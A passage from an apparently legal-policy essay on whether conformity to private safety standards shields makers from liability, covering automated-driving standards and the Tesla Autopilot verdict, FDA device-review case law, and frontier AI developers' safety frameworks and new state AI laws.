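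NHTSA therefore does much of its work after crashes. It investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla responded with a voluntary recall. NHTSA then opened a second investigation to assess whether that was adequate and noted 20 crashes since the recall, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

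### What the private standards require

SAE J3016 divides driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 car helps with both, but the driver must always watch the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and can ask the human to take over. Level 4 needs no human backup within its permitted conditions, and Level 5 works everywhere. SAE intended the document to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". A car's level describes how the human and the system are supposed to divide the driving, but not whether the system does its part safely.

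ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. A camera may work as designed and still fail to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. Developers who follow the standard look for such shortcomings and for ways people might foreseeably misuse the system.

UL 4600, which is meant for vehicles that operate without a human driver, requires a written safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that its vehicle avoids pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, argue that the sensors detect them early enough for it to stop, and attach the test results. The developer can choose its own engineering methods. UL supplies criteria that an independent assessor can use to judge the case.

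None of these documents sets a limit on how many crashes are acceptable. SAE announced in 2018 that it would develop another standard for measuring how well automated vehicles drive, but it planned to leave the thresholds for acceptable performance to regulators and the market. The regulators thought it was too early to set thresholds.

### How Mobileye's model became IEEE 2846

IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions an automated car should make about other road users. It grew out of work by Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought in 2017. That year, Mobileye published a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which sets rules for safe driving and assigns blame for crashes. If a car follows the rules and is still in a crash, someone else is responsible under the model.

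One of its rules gives the minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and u is the speed of the car ahead. The following car takes time ρ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car ahead brakes at a rate of at most B.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 25 meters per second (56 mph), and the following car needs half a second to respond, during which it accelerates at up to 2 meters per second squared, and then brakes at 5. If the car ahead can brake at 8, the safe distance is 41 meters. If the developer assumes that it can brake at only 6, the distance falls to 28 meters. This assumption affects both how cautiously the following car drives and when it is blameless under the model.

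In 2019, IEEE began work on a standard. Jack Weast, an Intel engineer, chaired the working group, and Intel offered Mobileye's model as a starting point. The original project title referred to "a formal model" for the decisions of automated vehicles. The standard IEEE published in 2022 has a narrower purpose. Its binding part lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behavior that developers must consider when they build their own safety models. A non-binding part describes features the contributed models shared and gives examples.

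The final text kept Mobileye's basic approach of assuming explicit limits on what other drivers might do, but it did not make the company's formula compulsory, so a competitor with a different model can conform. This is some evidence that a company that chairs a committee can't simply turn its own product into the rule. But the standard also leaves the numbers to developers. In the example above, a car that kept 28 meters away and one that kept 41 could both come from companies that had considered how hard the car ahead might brake. The standard would therefore give little help to a jury deciding whether 28 meters was enough.

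### Few companies with conformity to prove

Marchant found that no manufacturer had publicly committed to conform to the safety standards, even though the companies praised them in various forums. As of July 2025, therefore, no manufacturer could make full use of the partial shield he proposes.

A company with a good safety record may prefer to cite its results. Marchant cites an analysis by the insurer Swiss Re of 25 million miles driven by Waymo's automated cars. It found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Such figures are better evidence of overall safety than a certificate for good procedures would be, but they don't show whether a particular car should have avoided a particular crash, which is usually what the jury has to decide.

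### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The system limited its own speed to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

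The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or apply the emergency brakes. The two sides disputed whether McGee had disabled automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. In three months of owning the car, he had triggered 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned it on again.

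According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have geofenced Autopilot, meaning that the car would check its location and block drivers from turning the system on outside the roads it was meant for.

### How Tesla used J3016

Tesla replied that its design followed industry standards. Under SAE's guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use its features, so Tesla argued that leaving the choice to McGee met the industry's expectations. The plaintiffs answered that Cadillac already geofenced its Super Cruise system. They also cited federal crash investigators' 2017 recommendation that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

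Judge Beth Bloom let the design claim go to trial, holding that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could turn it on where it was not designed to work (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). At trial, the plaintiffs' lawyer asked Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, why Tesla had not geofenced Autopilot "when other manufacturers were" (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies*, 2025).

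J3016 was weak support for Tesla's position. A definition of Level 2 can make the driver responsible for deciding when to use the system without implying that the manufacturer should let drivers use it anywhere. Tesla's better argument was based on what its competitors did. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and that only one, the Cadillac CT6, had geofencing. It added that Cadillac's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel, while Autopilot did not. Toyota made a similar comparison in *Kim*, and the jury found for Toyota. But the comparison could also hurt Tesla, because Cadillac resembled the one towing company in *The T.J. Hooper* that supplied its tugs with radios.

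Tesla had a stronger argument about emergency braking. It argued that industry standards and NHTSA's own tests in 2019 covered rear-end collisions with vehicles in the same lane, and that no car on the market would have stopped for the side of a Tahoe parked off the road. It also said that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms, and that a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

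The standards aimed more directly at safety helped neither side much. UL first published UL 4600 a year after the crash, and it covers vehicles without a human driver. IEEE 2846 came later still. ISO had published a preliminary version of ISO 21448 in early 2019, but it addresses foreseeable misuse, which would fit the plaintiffs' theory better than Tesla's.

### The verdict and the fight over punitive damages

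In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

The verdict does not show how much J3016 mattered to the jurors. They may have considered it when they assigned most of the blame to the driver, but McGee had admitted taking his eyes off the road and running the stop sign, so they had plenty of reason to blame him without it.

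The punitive damages are more surprising because courts generally refuse them against companies that followed the relevant standards. Judge Bloom declined Tesla's request to tell the jury that compliance with industry standards ruled out punitive damages under Florida law. Tesla raised the point again after the trial, and in February 2026 she upheld the full award, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

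In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida state appeals court had already rejected a claim for punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case. The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined, calls the facts of the two cases nearly identical and argues that federal judges applying Florida law must follow the decision.

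*Banner* is Tesla's best authority on punitive damages. The brief's broader claim that the Model S "met or exceeded all then-applicable industry standards" is weaker than it sounds, because J3016 is a set of definitions, which a car cannot exceed. The business groups also warn that Tesla might have reduced its legal exposure by offering no driver assistance at all. This concern is fair if juries treat each safety feature as a reason to demand another. But the plaintiffs' complaint about geofencing was that Tesla let people use a feature in places where, according to its own manual, they shouldn't.

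The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, Electrek reported. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). If the court agrees with *Banner*, following common practice could become a strong defense against punitive damages in Florida, even when a jury has found the company's product defective.

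### Automation levels and advertising

In a second case, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, buyers say Tesla misled them about a product it called "Full Self-Driving". Hurwitz and Lu use the case to show how a standard can matter in court even when a design's safety is not in dispute.

The dispute is partly over whether Tesla's statements implied a higher level of automation than its cars had, and whether Tesla sought the permissions that California associates with SAE Level 3. The court can use the terms of SAE's levels in deciding what a reasonable buyer would have understood.

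Tesla's defense in *Benavides* depended on Autopilot being a Level 2 system under J3016, which meant that drivers had to supervise it constantly. The more firmly a company insists in a crash case that drivers must supervise its system, the easier it becomes for customers to argue that its advertising about cars that drive themselves was false.

### When a federal standard blocks the lawsuit

A binding federal standard can protect a manufacturer far more than any of these private documents can, but only in unusual circumstances. The leading case is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was badly hurt in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for not installing one.

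The federal standard for that model year required manufacturers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of their cars. Regulators chose a gradual introduction because they wanted to compare a mix of devices on the road and feared a public backlash if they required airbags everywhere at once. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Geier's claim conflicted with this plan because it would have required an airbag in every similar car, and that federal law therefore displaced the claim.

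The clause preserving common-law liability for companies that meet federal vehicle standards did not save Geier's claim, though it later allowed the suit in *Kagan v. Harley-Davidson* to proceed. The Court read the clause as preserving lawsuits in general but not those that would defeat the purpose of a federal rule. Most suits don't, because a federal standard is usually a minimum and a state court can require more without interfering with it. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the federal rule had let Mazda choose between two kinds of belt, but the Court allowed a claim over a lap belt because, unlike in *Geier*, giving manufacturers the choice was not a significant aim of the rule.

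Without a federal standard for automated driving, a company has little basis for using *Geier* to block a claim about how its software drives. NHTSA's statement that such a standard would be premature probably doesn't help the company either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not stop a man from suing over his wife's death.

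A future federal rule could change this. Hurwitz and Lu note that if a regulator deliberately permits several designs while a technology develops, a company can argue that a lawsuit demanding one of them would undermine federal policy. Carmakers might be able to make that argument if an NHTSA rule let them choose between geofencing and another way of preventing misuse, and if NHTSA had a reason for wanting both on the road.

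## Medical devices: recognized standards, federal clearance and lawsuits

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale and decides which private standards it will accept. Automated driving has no federal agency that does this. The FDA uses two main kinds of review, and the kind a device went through largely determines whether an injured patient can sue over its design.

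### How the FDA uses private standards

Anyone can ask the FDA to recognize a standard. The agency says in *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* that it intends to answer within 60 days, may recognize all, part or none of the standard, and publishes its reasons. FDA staff also sit on the committees that write the standards, so the agency can influence a draft before deciding whether to recognize it.

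Once the FDA has recognized a standard, a manufacturer can submit a declaration of conformity, a statement that its device meets the standard. It can then often send the agency less test documentation. To make this declaration, the manufacturer must follow the standard exactly, as the FDA (2018) explained in a webinar. A manufacturer that deviates from the standard may still cite it, but not in a declaration.

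Conforming to a recognized standard doesn't guarantee that a company may sell its device. Since companies declare the conformity of their own products, the FDA also runs a voluntary program with accredited testing laboratories, which gives it more confidence in the results.

Recognition reduces the paperwork a company sends to the FDA. It does not give the company a defense in court.

### Two routes to market

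Congress set up the present system in 1976, after an intrauterine contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield was linked to serious infections and several deaths. The riskiest new devices, such as replacement heart valves, normally need premarket approval. The manufacturer submits its studies, a full description of the design and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The FDA then weighs the device's likely benefits against its risks. After approval, the company needs the FDA's permission to make any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

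A device can avoid this process if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Under a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the original law, the manufacturer must show that the new device has the same intended use as the older one, and that any differences in technology do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The older device may also have entered the market this way.

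The Supreme Court cited the figures below in its two main decisions on these routes. The review times date from 1987.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Substantial equivalence to an existing device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Average FDA review | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Devices authorized in 2005 | 3,148 | 32 |
| State-law claims over the design | Can generally proceed | Mostly barred |

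### Lohr: a cleared pacemaker part

In October 1982, Medtronic notified the FDA that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA cleared it by the end of November. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with one of these leads in 1987. The pacemaker failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. She sued under Florida law for negligence and strict liability.

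Medtronic argued that federal law displaced her claims. The 1976 statute bars states from imposing any safety "requirement" on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It agreed with the lower court that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had never required the lead to have a particular design, so a jury could find the design defective without contradicting the agency. The FDA had also told Medtronic in its clearance letter that the decision did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device".

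Medtronic also had to follow federal rules on manufacturing and labeling, but these applied to nearly all devices and were too general to displace Lohr's claims. The Court added that a state may award damages when the duties it imposes match the federal ones, because the threat of damages only gives a company another reason to obey them.

### Riegel: an approved catheter

In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to try to widen Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and set a pressure limit of eight atmospheres. The doctor had inflated the balloon to ten. Riegel survived after emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture.

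The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) had premarket approval, and the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred the claims. The FDA had reviewed the device itself for safety, and Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as approved. A verdict that the catheter should have been safer under New York law would have imposed a different requirement. The Court could rely on Congress's express words, whereas in *Geier*, the airbag case, it had to infer a conflict with federal policy.

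Justice Scalia also defended the result on policy grounds. A jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", he wrote, because the patients whom the device helped are not in court. The FDA considers both the patients a device helps and those it harms. Supporters of a safe harbor for AI could make the same argument, but it depends on an expert body having weighed the product's benefits and risks. The auditor who certified the chatbot company's management system under ISO/IEC 42001 did not do this. Even a 510(k) clearance is closer to premarket approval than that certificate is, because it at least concerns a specific product.

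Patients can still bring "parallel" claims, which allege that the maker of an approved device broke a federal requirement. For instance, if Medtronic had made the catheter differently from the approved design, federal law would not prevent New York from awarding damages. The Riegels raised this argument too late for the Court to consider it.

Justice Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that the exception does not help people injured by a device that met every requirement and still proved unsafe. The statute gave them no federal compensation either. She doubted that Congress, reacting to the Dalkon Shield, had meant to take away their right to sue without saying so. Justice Stevens accepted her account of the history but joined most of the majority opinion because he thought the statute's wording barred these claims.

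### Keeping 510(k) clearance from the jury

In *Lohr*, the Supreme Court decided that patients could sue over a cleared device, but it did not decide whether the manufacturer could tell jurors about the clearance. That question came up repeatedly in lawsuits over pelvic mesh, which surgeons implant to support weakened tissue. More than 70,000 of these cases were in federal court.

Donna Cisson's lawsuit was the first to reach a verdict. She suffered severe pain after receiving a mesh made by C.R. Bard, and in 2013 a jury awarded her $250,000 in compensation and $1.75 million in punitive damages. Judge Joseph Goodwin had not let Bard present the mesh's 510(k) clearance as evidence that the company had acted reasonably.

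The Fourth Circuit upheld that decision in *Cisson v. C. R. Bard, Inc.* (2016). It accepted for the sake of argument that the evidence was relevant, but said the evidence's value depended on how well the regulatory process protected consumers. A 510(k) clearance might say something about a product's safety, the court wrote, but "it does not say very much that is specific". Jurors would also have had to hear hours or days of testimony on how thorough the FDA's review was and whether Bard had disclosed everything it should have, and might then have assumed that a compliant product was safe.

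The ruling also applied to punitive damages, where compliance usually helps a company most. Cisson had shown the jury a safety sheet in which the supplier of the mesh's raw plastic warned against permanently implanting it in people, and emails suggesting that Bard executives wanted to keep suppliers from learning how the company used the plastic. Bard answered that the warning applied to the raw pellets, not the finished fiber. The court thought the clearance had little bearing on whether Bard had acted willfully. It upheld similar exclusions in *Huskey v. Ethicon, Inc.* (2017) and in a 2018 case in which four women had each won more than $4 million from Boston Scientific.

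Defense lawyers object that this treats the 510(k) process as if it had not changed since the pacemaker in Lohr went through it. Yeary (2016), writing on the Drug and Device Law blog, noted that the FDA now says principles of safety and effectiveness underlie its decisions on equivalence, and that not every clearance goes back to a device from before 1976. The Fourth Circuit had already replied that a jury could not learn from the agency's assurances how much safety information a clearance contained. On the same blog, Bexis complained that FDA compliance almost always either ends a case or is inadmissible.

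New Jersey's highest court took a middle position in *Elizabeth Hrymoc v. Ethicon, Inc* (2023). It agreed that 510(k) evidence is generally inadmissible, but it ordered a new trial in the case of Mary McGinnis, another Bard patient. Her lawyers had repeatedly told the jury that Bard ran no clinical trials before selling its mesh, and the court held that Bard should have been allowed to answer that the FDA had cleared the products without requiring any. Two members of the court would ordinarily have admitted 510(k) evidence for devices like Bard's. They observed that most of the federal rulings against admitting it originated with a single trial judge, which makes the apparent consensus among courts less impressive.

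An AI developer that cites a certificate in court could face the same objection Bard did. A judge may exclude the certificate if jurors would need several days of testimony to understand how little the auditor examined.

### The DePuy ASR hip

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, sold two versions of a hip implant called the ASR, both with a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. The ASR XL was part of a total hip replacement. The other version was for resurfacing, a newer procedure that capped the top of the thigh bone and left more of the bone in place.

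DePuy launched both versions in Europe in 2003. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, found that the company had met the European standards, which covered how to test wear on a mechanical simulator. European rules did not require DePuy to test the implants in patients first. A private certifier, BSI, reviewed the submission, but the scientific case for the product stayed confidential.

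In the United States, the resurfacing version needed premarket approval, and the FDA asked for a clinical study. After two years, 4.9 percent of the patients with the implant had had fractures. DePuy withdrew its application, although some American surgeons used the implant anyway. The ASR XL needed only 510(k) clearance, which it received without a clinical study.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the basis for that clearance back more than five decades, through a chain of 95 similar devices. Although each step could be a modest change from the one before, the latest implant ended up very different from the earliest.

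The simulator tests probably missed the danger of wear at the edge of the cup. In 2008, David Langton, a surgical researcher in northern England, told a conference that the ASR's cup was too shallow, so its edge rubbed against the ball and shed metal. ISO's *Implants for surgery* (2018) explains that the earlier ISO wear tests assumed a correctly positioned cup and normal walking. It added a test for loading on the edge of the cup, eight years after DePuy recalled the ASR. Cohen does not name the standards DePuy used, so it is an inference that DePuy relied on these ISO tests.

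Registries, which record how often surgeons have to replace each type of implant, found the problem by counting failures:

- In 2007, the Australian registry reported that surgeons had replaced 5.16 percent of ASR implants within two years. The expected rate for hip implants was about 1 percent a year.
- At five years, the Australian figure for the resurfacing version was 10.9 percent, against 4 percent for other resurfacing implants, according to *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*.
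- In 2010, the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate for the ASR XL at about 13 percent, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

The Australian registry warned DePuy and regulators 17 times between 2007 and 2009. According to Cohen, the company blamed surgeons' technique and told its sales staff to keep promoting the implant. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010, after selling more than 93,000. The company told Cohen that it had acted at the appropriate time given the information available.

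In November 2013, Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle an estimated 8,000 American cases. *US company to pay $2.5B in hip replacement suits (Update)* (Seewer, 2013) reported that patients were to receive roughly $250,000 each. The companies later paid states another $120 million over their marketing of the ASR XL and a second metal hip, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office.

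Patients could sue over the ASR XL's design because its FDA review was weak. If the FDA had given the implant premarket approval, *Riegel* would have barred most of those claims. But the clinical study required for approval might have kept the implant off the market, as it did with the resurfacing version.

### PIP and its certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its outside certifier for years. European rules required makers of breast implants to hire a "notified body", a private organization authorized to assess devices and their manufacturers. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which reviewed the design documents and certified the quality system. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never tested the implants or examined the company's purchasing records.

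PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, and had to take all necessary steps only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the question of when patients could claim damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2020 it accepted in another PIP case that a notified body can be liable to patients for neglecting its duties. A Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

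The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. An audit of an AI developer's management system could have the same weakness as TÜV's visits if the auditor sees only documents the company prepared and never tests the model.

### AI-enabled devices

The FDA has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them through 510(k). Under *Lohr*, makers of 510(k) devices generally remain open to lawsuits over design. The recognized standards that apply to medical software include ISO 14971, on risk management, and IEC 62304, on how to develop and maintain software. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists both as examples of recognized standards and notes that conformity may not be enough for approval. Both are process standards, so neither limits how many strokes a program that reads brain scans may miss.

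On February 2, 2026, the FDA's new quality regulation made ISO 13485, a private management standard, binding on device makers, including those that use AI. Certification to the standard does not exempt a company from FDA inspections. The change is also unlikely to block lawsuits, since *Lohr* held that general manufacturing rules did not displace a patient's claims. Because the standard is now binding, the change could even help some plaintiffs.

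The FDA has also adapted its reviews to software that changes after release. Under guidance reissued in August 2025, a company can include in its application a description of planned updates to an AI model and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. In a lawsuit, the plan would give both sides a record of what the company had promised to check before each update.

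In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy on software that helps doctors make decisions, so more of these products can reach the market without its review. Developers of the unreviewed products will have no FDA approval to block a lawsuit or clearance to show a jury, so private standards may become more important to their defense.

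## The safety frameworks that frontier AI developers write for themselves

No American agency reviews frontier AI models before release the way the FDA reviews heart valves. For many of these models, the closest thing to a safety standard is a document their developer wrote. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety framework. METR found that these policies share features such as capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and needs new safeguards.

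A court can measure a company's care against its safety framework only if the framework specifies what the company must do, and when, in terms that outsiders can check. Current frameworks only partly do this.

### Three frameworks compared

The best-known examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

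| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas, including cybersecurity | "Critical Capability Levels" and, since April 2026, "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas |
| Who decides | The CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval in some cases | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | The company, by internal judgment |
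| How the text changes | The board approves changes; nine versions since September 2023 | The company revises it; second version since April 2025, with a rewrite reported in August 2026 | The company revises it; four versions since May 2024 |

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a trigger that outsiders can check. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If better chips and methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, progress at double speed would make it 81 times more effective, as much as two ordinary years. Both the normal rate and the cause of any speedup have to be estimated.

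In a securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, the company had published a safety report saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

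In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data, and if experts with that much access can't be sure whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a jury will struggle too.

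OpenAI's triggers are simpler. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

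That trigger worked in the sense that the company publicly announced its model had reached it, but what should happen next is less clear. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework sets no level of assurance for the safeguards, so it "isn't much of a commitment". This matters in a lawsuit because a company can conform to the framework by having safeguards, without showing how often they fail.

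Google DeepMind (2025) says that its risk assessments include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. This is closer to what a court needs, but the company makes those decisions itself. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the stronger security requirements in the latest version but called the governance section thin and the external accountability limited.

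Anthropic gives outsiders somewhat more of a role. Its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve. An outside review is required when a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers can criticize the company's decision but can't overrule it.

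### How the companies have changed their commitments

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and presents much of the rest of its policy as recommendations for the whole industry.

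The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause at other times. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is evidence of care, but because the policy makes most pauses optional, a plaintiff would struggle to show from the policy alone that not pausing was careless.

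Smaller revisions have loosened some commitments and tightened others. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to stop. In April 2026, it let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the unredacted risk reports, and required only that at least 200 employees see them. The same revision required the company to disclose when it had removed material from the public version.

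OpenAI loosened its limits on releasing models in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new text, OpenAI could release a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and would consider releasing one with critical risk if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion from the framework to its other policies.

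OpenAI changed direction in August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and the first warnings about Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring would add about 20 percent to computing costs. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as something it was still working toward.

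A plaintiff could use these revisions to ask why a company dropped a precaution it had once thought necessary, and the company could answer that it had learned from experience. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It gave a similar reason, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also made the policy easier to meet.

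### Why the outside standards don't fill the gap

A developer that finds its own framework too weak as evidence might turn to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but neither sets a level of acceptable risk.

NIST asks an organization to decide how much risk management it needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance", so a company that accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure and a company that accepts one in a million can both follow its framework. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that NIST also leaves organizations free to apply the framework according to their needs and resources. A later, more specific NIST document on generative AI suggests a plan for halting work on a system that "poses unacceptable negative risk", but the company still decides what is unacceptable.

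ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation. A bank and a chatbot company can both use it because it doesn't prescribe results. Managers benefit from that flexibility, but it makes the standard much less useful to a jury deciding whether a particular product was safe enough.

Rafal Fryc is more optimistic, writing in *Incentives or Obligations?* that following these standards "can prove dispositive in most strict liability cases relating to AI". In the decisions that Hurwitz and Lu collected, however, conforming to a standard almost never settled a case by itself.

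The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could in principle agree on the missing limits. Competing developers can use it to turn their separate practices into shared guidance. A threshold that several rivals accept would be better evidence of what the industry considers reasonable than one company's policy, but the companies would still be setting the standard for their own conduct.

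### State laws that enforce a company's own text

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how they use outside standards. All three are now law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms. The laws apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

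*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the Illinois framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, reviews before release and protection against theft of the model. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. California asks developers whether and how far they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum could plausibly count as the last of these.

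The laws leave most of a framework's content to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California relies on companies to design their own risk practices because they hold much of the expertise, and that it gives government the means to check their claims.

This gives the company's text legal force. If a developer's framework promises a cybersecurity test before every major release and the company skips one, the state could act against it even if no law mentions that test. A developer that had promised less would not be in violation, so developers have an incentive to make vague promises unless regulators insist on detail. According to the Carnegie report, California had still not settled how much detail to require in November 2026.

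In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state can enforce its framework rules yet, because New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's framework duties and annual independent audits begin a year later. Even California is at the beginning of implementation, according to the Carnegie report.

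These laws would do little to help the family in the chatbot case. The Illinois law does not let injured people sue under it, and all three laws focus on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If a developer broke a rule about mass casualties, a court would probably not treat that as proof that the developer was careless toward one teenager.

Lawyers also need to check which document California can enforce. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it handles SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance frameworks. A promise in the better-known policy may therefore be missing from the enforceable frameworks.

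### The White House accord

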